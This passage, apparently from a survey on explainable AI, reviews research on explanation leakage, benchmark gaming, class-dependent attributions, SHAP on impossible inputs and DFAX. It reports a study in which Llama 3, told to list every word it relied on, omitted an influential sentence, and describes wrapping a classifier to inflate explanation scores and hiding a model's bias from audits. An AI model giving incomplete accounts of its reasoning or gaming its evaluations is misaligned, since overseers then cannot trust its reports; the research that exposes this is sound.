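| A patch whose position signals the label | Yes | 0.51 | −0.69 | −5.95 |
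| The patch that most favours the predicted label | Yes | 0.69 | −0.41 | −1.30 |
| Only the animal that the colour points to | Yes | 0.69 | −0.41 | −0.87 |

Only STRIPE-X ranks all three leaking explanations last. Guessing without any input would score −0.69, so a STRIPE-X score below that is a sign of leakage. This sign is only as reliable as the networks that estimate the two parts of the score. When α is large, a small error in the estimated information can give a low score to an explanation that does not leak.

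Puli and colleagues applied the same test to explanations in which a language model lists the words behind its own answer. They gave Llama 3 short reviews built from one template, with one adjective for the writer's day and another for the film. A closing sentence either left the adjectives as they were or told the reader to swap them. The prompt told the model to list every word it had relied on. On more than 70% of the reviews, Llama 3 listed the adjective that described the film but omitted the closing sentence, even though its choice of adjective changed when that sentence changed. The STRIPE-X score, computed on the five most common selections, was −2.78. The result shows that telling a model to list every word it relied on does not ensure that it will, but one model and one artificial template can't establish how often language models in general leave words out.

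REAL-X, the method designed to prevent encoding, also failed to prevent it. On the image task, it always chose only the animal that the colour pointed to, and in a simulation with a control flow feature, it made the matching choice on at least 80% of inputs. Oosterhuis and colleagues had also found that its error was below the limit for selectors without leakage. Yet *Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026), a more recent paper on selectors, still lists REAL-X among the methods that avoid leakage.

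The disagreement is mostly about what leakage means. REAL-X's predictor is trained on random masks, so it cannot learn to decode the label from which features are masked. But its selector still takes the whole instance as input, and can pick whichever feature leads that predictor to the right label. In the three-coin example, showing a when c = 1 raises the accuracy of a reader who knows nothing about the rule, because a is then the coin that matters. Ellinson and colleagues are concerned with predictors that exploit the pattern of masked features. The other two groups ask whether the selection depends on anything hidden, and by that standard training the predictor separately is not enough to prevent leakage.

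Ellinson and colleagues propose Hide&Seek, which trains the selector and predictor together but removes the mask that the selector could use to send the predictor a code. It mixes each feature with a random value in a proportion that the selector chooses, so an unimportant feature becomes mostly noise. They give the example of a café whose profit depends on iced drinks in warm weather and hot chocolate in cold weather. If hidden features are set to zero, the selector can zero the temperature on every warm day, and the predictor learns that zero means warm. If the temperature is replaced with a random one instead, the predictor has no fixed value to recognise.

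They state that this guarantees no leakage when the random values follow the distribution of the hidden features given the shown ones. In practice, Hide&Seek draws each value independently, which is easier. A predictor could then in principle detect implausible combinations, though they found no sign of this in their experiments, even with highly correlated features. The selector still has access to the whole instance, so the design does not enforce the condition of Oosterhuis and colleagues.

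### Gaming the benchmarks

Explanations that depend on almost nothing in the model can also score highly. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) explained a film-review classifier using only its predicted label. For each review, they listed the words most typical of that label in the training data. The classifier was right on 92.5% of reviews, while EVAL-X was right on 83.7% when given ten such words and 92.4% when given 100. Hsia and colleagues count an explanation as detected only if accuracy drops by more than ten points, so these explanations pass.

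This is compatible with the proof that EVAL-X weakly detects encoding, because the two results concern different measurements. The proof applies to the log-probability at its maximum, whereas Hsia and colleagues measured accuracy, which does not fall when a correct prediction becomes too confident. Their explanations also came close to the maximum but did not have to reach it. Both results imply that a good EVAL-X score does not rule out leakage in an explanation.

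Their other attack changes neither the explanation nor the model's ordinary predictions. Two popular scores, comprehensiveness and sufficiency, measure how far the model's confidence falls when the highlighted words are removed and how well it holds up when only those words remain. Hsia and colleagues wrapped the classifier in a second program that detects these altered texts and returns whatever confidence would raise the score. On the film reviews, the sum of the two scores, which has a maximum of 1, rose from 0.37 to 0.82 for LIME. For randomly chosen words it rose from −0.05 to 0.77, well above LIME's original score. The attack works without leaking information through the choice of words, because the scores depend on how a model treats inputs it never receives in use, and its owner can set that behaviour freely.

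### Attributions computed for one class

Nobody trains a partner network to read LIME or SHAP output, so a code like the one for digits cannot arise. But if a developer trains a network to output the coefficients of a local linear model and rewards it for accurate predictions, the coefficients could encode the label, as *Have We Learned to Explain?* points out.

Ordinary LIME and SHAP can leak in another way, because both explain one class at a time. If a model returns several probabilities, the user must choose which one to explain. In *Don't be fooled*, Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023) call a method class-dependent if its attributions change with that choice. They consider a reader who receives only the features with the highest attributions, as a clinician might when software highlights the key passages of a long record.

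The problem is worst when the explainer receives the true label, as it may when someone analyses past cases. Suppose some loan applicants have missed payments but have had the same job for years. The missed payments alone would suggest an 80% chance of default, the steady job alone 20%, and both together 50%. An explainer that used one feature to explain the true label would show the missed payments of those who defaulted and the steady jobs of those who repaid. A reader who saw only that feature would give the correct outcome an 80% chance in every case, although the full application supports only 50%. Jethani and colleagues prove that class-dependent attributions can in this way make a few features predict better than all of them. In their example, a discharge summary says that a patient "denies chest pain". If the explanation drops the word "denies", a 55% chance of readmission can look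 like 80%.

Using the predicted class instead solves part of the problem. The predicted class depends only on the input, so the explanation does too, and no forecast computed from the input can on average beat the true probabilities given the whole input. Jethani and colleagues use this to show that such explanations do not leak the true label on average. But they also prove that, for individual inputs, the selected features can make the predicted class look more likely than it is. If the bank shows the refused applicant only the three attributions that count against her (+0.25, +0.14 and +0.06), and she adds them to the average of 0.20, she gets 0.65 instead of 0.62. The exaggeration is small here, but larger when the evidence is more evenly balanced.

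Jethani and colleagues tested ten methods on heart recordings, photographs of the retina and hospital discharge notes. A separate network, trained on random masks as EVAL-X is, predicted the label from the top-ranked features of each instance. When the explainers received the true label, many class-dependent methods selected features that predicted it better than the full input did, on all three datasets. Part of that excess could be error in the evaluating network. Methods that provably cannot leak on average also did slightly better than the full input in places, which suggests roughly how large the error is, but the class-dependent methods exceeded the full input by more.

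As an alternative, Jethani and colleagues propose SHAP-KL, which changes the value function. It scores a set of known features by how closely the resulting probabilities match those for the complete input:

v(S) = −KL( p(y | x) ‖ p(y | x_S) )

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. For the refused applicant, the default probability with no features known is 0.20, and its divergence from 0.62 is about 0.42. A set of features that raises the probability to 0.90 has a divergence of 0.28. Ordinary SHAP would treat 0.90 as a bigger step towards default than 0.62, while SHAP-KL treats it as overshooting. A steady job that brings the probability back down to 0.62 therefore receives a positive value. The disadvantage is that a positive value no longer shows whether a feature counted for or against the applicant, which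 is probably what she most wants to know.

SHAP-KL's advantage was uneven for the predicted class, where true-label leakage is no longer an issue on average. The score was again an average log-probability over selections of every size.

| Method | Heart recordings | Retina photographs | Discharge notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | −0.095 | −1.594 | −0.614 |
| SHAP | −0.097 | −1.598 | −0.615 |
| SHAP-KL | −0.073 | −1.596 | −0.618 |

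SHAP-KL was clearly better on the heart recordings but no better on the other two datasets. A faster, learned version had the best score on the retina photographs, −1.400. Jethani and colleagues therefore recommend methods like SHAP-KL when the explainer receives the true label, and leave the choice open when it uses the predicted class.

How features are ranked also matters. Their experiments kept the features with the highest signed scores, which drops evidence against the chosen class. In a two-class model, the SHAP values for one class are those for the other with the signs reversed, so ranking by absolute value gives the same list whichever class the user picks. That list keeps strong evidence both for and against the class, but it still depends on the hidden features.

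### What a cut-off can give away

In *Saliency Methods are Encoders*, Schwenke and Atzmueller (2024) looked for leakage in the ordering of attribution scores. They built datasets from AND, OR and XOR gates (XOR is true when exactly one input is true) and added a block of inputs that never affect the label. All inputs were independent, and the datasets covered every possible combination, so the researchers knew which values each label required. They trained neural networks on these data and computed scores with 12 methods, including KernelSHAP but not LIME. They then masked every input whose score fell below a cut-off and trained a new network on what was left.

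The new networks were often more accurate than the remaining values should allow. For AND and OR, educated guessing about the masked inputs could explain most of the excess accuracy, but for XOR a large excess remained unexplained. Schwenke and Atzmueller tested this more directly by looking for cases in which the unmasked relevant inputs were identical but the new network correctly gave different labels. The difference then had to come from the irrelevant inputs, particularly from which of them were unmasked. KernelSHAP and four other methods rarely produced such cases on the simpler datasets. On the hardest XOR dataset, with four possible values per input, every method produced them consistently.

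Schwenke and Atzmueller leave the cause open. A cut-off can be enough to produce this effect by itself, even with exact SHAP values. Suppose the bank's form has a fifth field, the postcode, which the model ignores, so that interventional SHAP always gives it zero. The bank shows every feature whose attribution is at least the average attribution for that applicant. Because of local accuracy, that average equals

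(f(x) − average prediction) / 5

For the refused applicant, the cut-off is 0.42 / 5, or 0.084, so her postcode, with an attribution of zero, stays hidden. For someone who scores 0.10, the cut-off is −0.02, so the postcode appears. The postcode appears exactly when the applicant's score is no higher than the average of 0.20, so it reveals whether the score is above average even though the model never uses it. Three of the four cut-offs in the experiments were also multiples of the average score.

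The experiments show that the selections contain this information and that a network can learn to extract it. A person looking at a few explanations is unlikely to decode it, but a network retrained on the selections for an automatic evaluation will. The evaluation may then credit the explainer for information that the visible values do not contain.

### Readers who already have the whole input

The no-leakage condition protects people who use the explanation in place of the input, such as the clinician who reads only the highlighted passages or a researcher who scores explanations by how well they predict. The refused applicant does not need it. She filled in the form and has the bank's decision, so the explanation cannot leak hidden values or the prediction to her. She wants to know how the model weighed the values she entered.

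For that purpose, dependence on the rest of the input is often desirable. If debt matters only for people with low incomes, whether debt belongs on her list depends on her income. An explainer that could not use her income to select features would produce a worse list. Jethani and colleagues defend class-dependent attributions on similar grounds in *Don't be fooled*. A chemist whose model predicts which molecules stop a bacterium from growing may want to see what raises that one probability. She explains the same class for every molecule, so the choice of class contains no information about any of them. Jethani and colleagues add that nobody has settled how best to evaluate such explanations.

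The absence of leakage is also only weak evidence that an explainer is good. An explainer that shows every applicant only their postcode does not leak, but it is useless if the model ignores postcodes.

An explanation can still mislead the applicant, even though she knows every value. If the bank sends her only the top two features, she will probably assume that the others did not matter. That assumption is wrong if an omitted feature determined which two appeared, as troponin determined which image to show. A complete list of attributions could show her that feature, provided the explainer gives it a nonzero share.

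## Explanations computed on artificial inputs or on data alone

Even when LIME and SHAP give a complete list of attributions, they calculate it from the model's outputs on altered inputs, some of which describe people who could not exist. Several researchers have tried to keep the altered inputs closer to real data. Li and Ting want explainers to stop using altered inputs altogether. Their definition of feature attribution comes closer to the independence requirement than any other published definition.

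### A four-year-old with a mortgage

LIME and SHAP both use the instance being explained, x, to build their queries. LIME weights its samples by their closeness to x, and the sampling versions of SHAP copy some of x's values into rows of reference data.

Suppose a model predicts people's yearly medical costs from their age and whether they have a mortgage, and the instance is a four-year-old without one. To find the output when only her age is known, SHAP enters age 4 in every reference row and runs the model on the results, so some of the inputs are four-year-olds with mortgages. *Variable importance without impossible data* (Mase, Owen and Seiler, 2022) gives other examples of what such mixing can produce, such as people who graduated from high school before they were born or patients whose systolic blood pressure is below their diastolic pressure.

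The model returns a number for a four-year-old with a mortgage, but no training case constrained that number. It can depend on arbitrary details of how the model was built, as in these two hypothetical decision trees.

| | Child, no mortgage | Adult, no mortgage | Adult, mortgage | Child, mortgage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the population | 20% | 40% | 40% | 0% |
| Tree A, which splits on mortgage first | 1,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
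| Tree B, which splits on age first | 1,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 | 1,000 |

Tree A never checks the age of anyone with a mortgage, and tree B never checks whether a child has a mortgage. The two trees make the same prediction for every real person. The child's prediction is 1,200 below the average of 2,200, so her attributions must add up to −1,200. For tree A, interventional SHAP gives −600 to her age and −600 to her lack of a mortgage. For tree B, it gives −1,000 and −200. Each list correctly describes its tree over all four combinations of age and mortgage status. But the lists differ only because the trees make different predictions for a child with a mortgage, a combination that never occurs.

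The problem arises whenever features constrain one another. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, point out that adding an expression that equals zero on all real data can change a model's interventional SHAP values without changing its predictions on that data. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) proves a related result for functions that are constant within each cell of a grid, when all the data lie along the diagonal. For any such function that fits the known predictions, one can choose values away from the diagonal that produce the same SHAP list. The list therefore reveals nothing about how the model treats real data beyond those predictions. A model's owner can choose outputs away from the real data that make a biased model's explanations look harmless.

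### Errors from spliced rows

Frye and colleagues measured the damage in a test where they knew the correct explanation. They generated 10,000 rows with 20 features each. In 99% of the rows, every feature was a noisy reading of one hidden value, either 0 or 1. In the other 1%, the first five features were readings of the opposite value. An outlier detector trained on these data classified every row correctly. A correct explanation of an outlier should give the five largest attributions to the first five features, because only those features break the pattern.

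Interventional SHAP got this wrong for a quarter of the outliers when there was very little noise, and for two thirds at the highest noise level. Observational SHAP made far fewer errors. Interventional SHAP's errors came from splicing rows together. If it copies some values from a row of zeros into a row of ones, the detector flags the mixture as an outlier, so SHAP compares the real outlier with artificial ones. The test suits observational SHAP, though, since these outliers differ from normal rows only in breaking the correlations that observational SHAP preserves.

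Frye and colleagues found a similar failure on real data, with a model that estimates the age of abalone. They averaged each feature's attributions over many animals to show how much of the model's accuracy the feature accounts for. With interventional SHAP, one feature had a large negative average, as if the model would be more accurate without it. Most of the features were closely related weights and lengths, so few of the artificial abalone made by combining measurements from different animals had plausible proportions. The averages from observational SHAP stayed positive.

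Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, simulated two features with a correlation of 0.85 and an outcome equal to the first feature. They compared the true function with a model that agreed with it on about 99.9% of the data, so that both had a test error of zero. Interventional SHAP ranked the first feature higher at all 500 instances for the true function, but ranked the second higher at more than half of them for the other model.

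*Explaining black box decisions by Shapley cohort refinement* (2019) used a working definition of "realistic" and found that sampling features independently creates many more unrealistic rows than held-out data contain. An explainer cannot simply filter these rows out because, according to Mase and colleagues, no method can reliably tell exactly where a distribution ends. They also disagree with Frye and colleagues about whether TreeSHAP avoids the problem. Mase and colleagues say that TreeSHAP uses only observed data, because it averages predictions over the leaves of the tree. Frye and colleagues found that TreeSHAP's averages roughly followed those of interventional SHAP on survey data about drug use, and they conclude that it does not solve the problem.

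### Keeping SHAP closer to the data

One repair gives more weight to reference rows that resemble the instance. Ghalebikesabi, Ter-Minassian and colleagues (2021), in *On Locality of Local Explanation Models*, call it Neighbourhood SHAP. It splices rows as usual but computes a weighted average of the outputs:

v(S) = Σᵢ wᵢ f(x_S, zᵢ) / Σᵢ wᵢ, with wᵢ = exp(−D²/σ²)

Here zᵢ is the set of replacement values from reference row i, and D is their distance from the values they replace. Giving the four-year-old a mortgage puts the replacement far from the original value, so impossible copies like this one get less weight. With a very large width σ, the method becomes KernelSHAP. As σ shrinks, every attribution approaches zero, because the attributions add up to f(x) minus the model's average output in the neighbourhood, and the neighbourhood shrinks to the instance. Trying another width needs no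 new queries, since only the weights change.

The change matters most for functions that behave differently in different regions of the input space. Ghalebikesabi and her co-authors use a model that returns 2x₂² if x₁ is positive and −x₂² otherwise. At x₂ = 2, the output jumps from −4 to 8 as x₁ passes zero. LIME and ordinary SHAP give x₁ the same attribution however far the instance is from the jump, while Neighbourhood SHAP gives it less as the distance grows.

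On real data, the narrower comparison can reverse the sign of a feature's attribution. In a model of daily bike rentals, the temperature on one hot day had a positive SHAP value but a negative Neighbourhood SHAP value at small widths. Rentals generally rise with temperature (a correlation of 0.47), but among days about as hot as this one the correlation was −0.08. This is close to zero, so it supports the negative sign only weakly, but it is clearer evidence that the overall trend no longer held on very hot days.

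To check whether the queries had become more realistic, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues trained classifiers to tell spliced rows from real ones. The classifiers did significantly worse when the replacement values came from a small neighbourhood. Attributions computed with small neighbourhoods also predicted the model's outputs near the instance better, especially in datasets with few features. Distances between rows are less informative when there are many features, and small neighbourhoods make the attributions more variable where data are sparse.

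Neighbourhood SHAP can also give a nonzero attribution to a feature that the model ignores. In the example of the two coins that agree 90% of the time, suppose f = x₁, the instance is (1, 1), and each mismatched coin halves a row's weight. The weighted average output is 0.78 when neither coin is known. When only x₂ is known, the distance is computed on x₁ alone, and the average falls to 0.67. Averaging over the two orders of revealing the coins gives attributions of 0.28 for x₁ and −0.05 for x₂.

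Observational SHAP uses no impossible rows. It gives the four-year-old −933 for her age and −267 for having no mortgage, whichever tree produced the prediction. These values are hard to estimate, and Frye and colleagues offer two methods. The first trains a network to generate realistic values for the missing features, and the network can be reused for any model of the same data. The second trains a network to predict the model's output directly from an incomplete input. This network has to be retrained for each model, but it was more accurate on all four datasets and needed roughly a tenth as many model evaluations. On drug-use data simple enough for an exact calculation, its squared error was 0.0441, compared with 0.0634 for splicing and a best possible 0.0436. Splicing's larger error shows only that it is a poor way to estimate observational values, which interventional SHAP is not meant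 to estimate.

In the simulation by Taufiq and colleagues, observational SHAP ranked the second feature higher for more than 30% of the instances, although the true function ignores it. Their method, ManifoldShap, splices rows like interventional SHAP but discards those outside a region chosen to contain the real data. ManifoldShap made the same mistake for 4% of the instances. With the model that differed outside the region, it ranked the second feature higher for about 10%, compared with more than half for interventional SHAP.

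ManifoldShap's output therefore depends on where the user draws the region's boundary. In the two-coin example, if the region includes pairs that disagree, ManifoldShap returns (0.5, 0), the same as interventional SHAP. If the user excludes those pairs as too rare, it returns (0.25, 0.25), which gives half the credit to the coin the model ignores.

### Explaining from real rows only

Cohort Shapley, which Mase and colleagues recommend, makes no new queries to the model. It uses a table of people and the predictions they received. For each set S of known features, v(S) is the average prediction for everyone similar to the instance on those features. The user has to define "similar", for example by dividing ages into three groups.

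Cohort Shapley needs only the predictions, so Mase and colleagues could apply it to COMPAS, a proprietary tool that scores criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending. According to the Cohort Shapley values, race raised the predicted risk of every Black defendant in the data and lowered that of every White defendant, although race was not an input to the tool. Mase and colleagues consider the ability to detect such effects an advantage for auditing, and Chen and colleagues say the same of observational SHAP. However, the values cannot show that the tool used race.

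Li and Ting's definition requires the explanatory model to come from a real, unmodified dataset X, drawn independently of the instance. A score is valid only if the distribution behind both X and the instance supports it. The definition therefore rules out using artificial inputs to produce a score.

DLIME, MAPLE and SLISE meet this definition because they fit simple models to real rows. An early form of Shapley explanation, which retrains the classifier on every subset of features, also meets it. LIME does not, because it generates artificial samples, and neither does the usual sampling version of SHAP, because it combines feature values from different rows.

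The retraining method shows how little the definition guarantees about the model. It needs 2ᵈ classifiers for d features, only one of which is the classifier being explained. Frye and colleagues trained all 1,024 for a dataset with ten features, and the resulting values agreed with observational SHAP. For the two coins, with x₁ as the label, a classifier that receives only x₂ would predict 0.9 when x₂ = 1, so x₂ would again get an attribution of 0.2 even though the original model ignores it.

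Li and Ting's own method is called DFAX (Distributional Feature Attribution eXplanations). It starts from the classifier's predictions for every row of X. For feature s of instance x, with predicted class y*, the score is

I(x, s | X) = pˢ(x | y*) − pˢ(x | all other classes)

Each term measures how common x's value of feature s is among the rows that the classifier puts in those classes. Suppose 24% of the customers a bank's model would refuse have missed three payments, and 4% of those it would accept have. An applicant who missed three payments would get a score of 0.20 for that feature. For continuous features, DFAX uses a smoothed density instead of a percentage. The scores do not add up to the prediction minus the average prediction. Once the predictions for X exist, DFAX needs only the predicted class of x, which makes it fast.

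### How DFAX performed

Li and Ting tested DFAX on ten tabular, text and image datasets, using 100 instances from each. They replaced the features one by one with random numbers, starting with the highest-scoring feature. The deletion score measures how much of the model's confidence in the predicted class remained, so lower is better. The insertion score measures how quickly that confidence returned as they restored the features, so higher is better.

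| Method | Meets the definition | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| DFAX | Yes | 0.324 | 0.771 |
| DLIME | Yes | 0.460 | 0.661 |
| LINEX | No | 0.529 | 0.633 |
| SLISE | Yes | 0.546 | 0.607 |
| Random ranking | | 0.571 | 0.584 |
| MAPLE | Yes | 0.567 | 0.580 |
| SHAP | No | 0.525 | 0.546 |

DFAX performed much better than the other methods, and it was also the fastest on the three datasets where Li and Ting compared running times. In a separate test on breast tumour tissue, they kept each sample's 157 highest-scoring genes out of 314 and randomised the rest. The classifier repeated its original prediction for 95.6% of the samples when DFAX chose the genes to keep, and for 79.5% when DLIME did.

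These results provide less evidence about the definition. MAPLE meets it but did worse than a random ranking on insertion, while LINEX, in the form tested here, does not meet it but came third on insertion. Avoiding artificial inputs therefore cannot fully explain why DFAX is effective.

The tests also run the classifier on artificial inputs. Li and Ting reply that their definition covers how an explainer builds an explanation, not how researchers evaluate it. That reply is consistent, but their objection to SHAP can also be raised against the scores. Sarpong and Commey warn that a classifier's response to such inputs may reflect a general failure on unfamiliar data rather than the importance of the removed features. Li and Ting also chose the settings for DFAX and several rivals using deletion and insertion scores on validation data, whereas for SHAP they could adjust only the reference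 sample.

DFAX also resembles the attack in which Hsia and colleagues listed the words most typical of the predicted label. DFAX uses the classifier's predictions for X, but like the attack, it favors values typical of the predicted class. In Li and Ting's examples from film reviews, it picks "compelling" and "bad" where DLIME picks "real" and "humor". DFAX's choices look more sensible, but a reader could have made them without the classifier.

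Explanations that score well may not help the people who use them, either. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared eight versions of Shapley values, including interventional and observational ones, in 3,735 case reviews by 37 participants, among them professional fraud analysts. No version made the reviewers' decisions more accurate than showing no explanation, although explanations made the reviewers more confident. Deletion scores and similar measures did not reliably predict which explanations people found clear.

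### Credit for a coin the model ignores

In the coin example, f = x₁ and the instance is (1, 1). Every row that the model puts in class 1 has x₁ = 1, and no other row does, so DFAX gives x₁ a score of 1 − 0 = 1. Among the rows in class 1, 90% have x₂ = 1, compared with 10% of the rest, so x₂ scores 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 even though the model ignores it.

| Method | x₁, which the model uses | x₂, which it ignores |
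|---|---|---|
| Interventional SHAP | 0.5 | 0 |
| Neighbourhood SHAP, as above | 0.28 | −0.05 |
| Observational SHAP | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| ManifoldShap without disagreeing pairs | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| DFAX | 1 | 0.8 |

The scales differ, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful. Li and Ting define a score as the influence of a feature's value on the classifier's prediction. The score of 0.8 is wrong by that definition, but it correctly measures how strongly x₂ = 1 is associated with class 1 in the data.

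DFAX can also miss features that the model uses, because it examines them one at a time. Suppose the coins are independent and the model returns 1 when they differ and 0 otherwise. In both classes, each coin shows 1 half the time, so DFAX gives both coins a score of zero. Interventional SHAP gives each coin 0.25 for the instance (1, 0), and because the coins are independent, it only evaluates the model on combinations that occur in the data.

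The catch-22 that Kumar and colleagues described remains for correlated features. Querying the model can separate their effects only by using rare or impossible inputs, and real rows cannot separate the effects of features that always move together. Li and Ting accept that LIME and SHAP have a different purpose, which is to describe the model's behaviour over the whole input space, but argue that most users care about the data the model was built for.

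A refused loan applicant who acts on her explanation is an exception. If she changes one feature but not the features that usually change with it, her new application is an unusual input, and the model's output on it decides whether she gets the loan.

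## Testing an explanation on data it has not seen

If the refused loan applicant uses her explanation to plan a new application, she applies it to a different input from the one it explains. The explanation's agreement with her present score of 0.62 does not show that it holds for the new input. Testing whether it holds more widely requires comparing it with the model's outputs on data the explainer did not use.

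### Tests that cannot fail

*Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) treats a local explanation as a simple rule plus the region of inputs where the rule should match the model. If the region contains only a single refused applicant, the rule "refuse" matches the model perfectly, but she learns nothing from it beyond the decision.

A test can use new data and still be circular. Selbæk and Hammer warn against predicting a new applicant's score from the SHAP values of past customers by adding the sum of each customer's values to the average prediction, then averaging the totals with more weight on customers who resemble the applicant. Because of local accuracy, each total is the model's score for that customer, whatever the individual attributions are. Dividing each customer's sum equally among the features would do exactly as well as SHAP, so the test only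 measures whether similar customers get similar scores.

LIME's R² measures how well the surrogate fits the altered copies, so it can at least be low. But *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* found that R² hardly changed between conditions in which LIME's attributions differed, so it is little help to a user choosing between two LIME lists.

### Rebuilding predictions from explanations

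Selbæk and Hammer assume that a description of how a model uses its features should make it possible to predict the model's outputs. They tested four methods: partial dependence plots (PDP), accumulated local effects (ALE), SHAP and LIME. ALE divides a feature's range into narrow intervals, measures how the model's output changes across each interval for the instances inside it, and adds up the changes. Like PDP, it produces one curve per feature.

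SHAP and LIME produce separate numbers for each instance, so Selbæk and Hammer need an extra step to combine them into a curve for each feature. For SHAP, they sort the training instances into 20 bins by the feature's value, average the feature's attributions within each bin, and join the averages. For LIME, they first turn each coefficient from a slope into a contribution by multiplying it by the difference between the instance's value and the feature's average, then follow the same steps.

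They then shift every curve so that it averages zero and predict the model's output for a new instance by reading the curves at its feature values:

g(x) = average prediction + c₁(x₁) + c₂(x₂) + … + c_d(x_d)

Only the constant in this formula is fitted. A flexible learner given the same curves could infer what they leave out, so its accuracy would partly reflect its own ability.

The score is R² on held-out data. It is 1 if g reproduces the model's outputs exactly, 0 if g does only as well as always predicting their average, and negative if g does worse.

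This test is harder to pass than a check of local accuracy. For example, a model might return 1 if two independent fair coins, A and B, both show 1, and 0 otherwise. When both show 1, each coin has a SHAP value of 0.375, and adding these to the average prediction of 0.25 gives the model's output of 1. When A shows 1 and B shows 0, A's SHAP value is 0.125. The SHAP curve for A averages these two values, giving 0.25 at A = 1, and the curve for B is the same. When both coins show 1, the prediction rebuilt from the curves is therefore 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.75 instead of 1. Over all four outcomes, the rebuilt predictions have an R² of 0.67.

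Selbæk and Hammer prove that when features are independent, the sum of the partial dependence curves is the best possible summary with one term per feature. Partial dependence gives the same curves as SHAP here, so no better set of curves exists for this model. The missing third of the variance comes from the interaction between the coins.

Their main comparison used 13 real datasets of 270 to 8,192 rows and four types of model: random forests, gradient boosting, neural networks and support vector machines. They repeated each experiment on 20 random splits, using three quarters of the rows for training and the rest for testing. The table gives the average R² against the model's outputs.

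| Method | Curves as they are | Curve values shuffled | Curves rescaled by regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.798 | −0.416 | 0.823 |
| ALE | 0.713 | −0.741 | 0.806 |
| PDP | 0.702 | −0.654 | 0.805 |
| LIME | 0.540 | −0.218 | 0.762 |

Shuffling keeps the size of every effect but assigns it to the wrong feature value. All four methods then score below zero, so a good score depends on which effect is assigned to each feature value.

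LIME gains most from rescaling (last column compared with the first) because ridge regression shrinks its coefficients and makes its curves too flat. Rescaling cuts SHAP's lead over PDP from 0.096 to 0.018, so the PDP curves mostly have the right shape but the wrong height. Selbæk and Hammer switched off LIME's division into ranges, so their results do not describe the package's default behaviour.

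The comparison might have favoured SHAP and LIME because only they go through the binning step. Selbæk and Hammer write that their control, the curves made from the model's bare predictions, did worse than every explanation method. But they compared it only with SHAP, PDP and ALE, and the evidence that ALE did better was weak (p = 0.08). After rescaling, the control scored about 0.78, higher than LIME's 0.762.

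Selbæk and Hammer also used the curves to predict the true outcomes. They scored the predictions by the area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. The original models averaged 0.917, the SHAP curves 0.895 and the PDP curves 0.890. A plain linear model that used no explanations scored 0.883, ahead of ALE (0.870) and LIME (0.845).

### When SHAP beats partial dependence

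Whether SHAP ranks first depends on the data. Selbæk and Hammer built nine synthetic designs in which they controlled the correlation between features and the strength of interactions. SHAP scored slightly below PDP on all five designs with independent features, by 0.005 on average. It beat PDP on 12 of the 13 real datasets, where features depend on one another.

The theory predicts the first result. With independent features, the partial dependence curves are already the best available, and estimating them through SHAP can only add noise. When features are correlated, partial dependence averages the model's output over combinations that rarely occur, such as many missed payments with hardly any debt. A binned SHAP curve averages over customers who have a similar number of missed payments, although each SHAP value may still be computed from unrealistic copies of a customer.

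A large change in score after rescaling is also a sign that features are dependent. With independent features, rescaling changed the PDP score by at most 0.4% in three of the four model families. At a correlation of 0.85, it raised the score by 59% for neural networks but only 3.9% for random forests. Selbæk and Hammer suspect, but did not test, that smooth models such as neural networks return more extreme outputs away from the data, while a random forest's outputs stay within the values it learned from real rows.

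### Do quality scores notice a damaged explanation?

Researchers have many scores for explanations. Selbæk and Hammer tested six, including their own, by adding increasing amounts of noise to the explanations' curves or shuffling the curve values. They recorded how often each score rated the original above the damaged version, which would happen half the time by chance.

| Score | What it rewards | Correct on average | Correct after shuffling |
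|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | Attributions that match output changes when features are reset | 98.0% | 99.8% |
| Held-out R² | Curves that reproduce the model's outputs | 96.7% | 99.5% |
| Max-sensitivity | Explanations that barely move when the input moves slightly | 95.8% | 95.6% |
| Infidelity | Attributions that match output changes under random noise | 73.8% | 34.7% |
| Sparseness | Attributions concentrated on few features | 34.6% | 29.1% |
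| Complexity | Attributions concentrated on few features, measured differently | 32.4% | 28.3% |

The damaged version usually scored better on sparseness and complexity, because noise tends to inflate some feature by chance and make the attributions look more concentrated. Infidelity was reliable under heavy noise but gave better scores to shuffled curves, probably because shuffling doesn't change the sizes of the effects.

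The top row is relevant to the independence requirement because faithfulness correlation, Bhatt and colleagues' measure, queries the model only on altered copies of the instance being explained. It detected damage at least as well as the held-out score, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.37). Max-sensitivity did well even though it does not compare the explanation with the model's outputs, which suggests that added noise is fairly easy to detect.

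Selbæk and Hammer acknowledge several limits. Their predictor has one curve per feature, so an explanation that conveys an interaction scores no higher for it. The score also does not measure whether a person could follow the explanation, and one that spread its content over forty features would still score highly. They did not test other numbers of bins. Their damage test alters curves, which may favour scores computed from curves. They also dropped a dataset on which PDP described a support vector machine so badly that the result dominated the averages, although they concede that this was their clearest real example of the failure their theory predicts.

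### Other people with the same explanation

Pooling many explanations into curves tests the explainer as a whole. Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, stay closer to the single case by looking at the other instances that an explanation covers. They define two measures for a classifier f and an explainer e, where x′ is a random instance from the population in which the system will operate:

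consistency at x = Pr( f(x′) = f(x), given that x′ receives the same explanation as x )

sufficiency at x = Pr( f(x′) = f(x), given that x's explanation also applies to x′ )

Suppose the bank tells the refused applicant, "You have missed three or more payments." If it gave 100 people this explanation and refused 95 of them, the explanation's consistency is 0.95. But the explanation may also be true of applicants who received a different one. If 300 applicants had missed three or more payments and the bank refused 240 of them, the explanation's sufficiency is 0.80.

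Consistency and sufficiency differ when an explainer leaks the decision through its choice of explanation. If the bank shows "two years in the job" only to people it refuses, consistency is perfect, because everyone who receives that explanation gets the same decision. Sufficiency also counts the people with two years in the job whom the bank accepted, so it is lower and reveals the leak.

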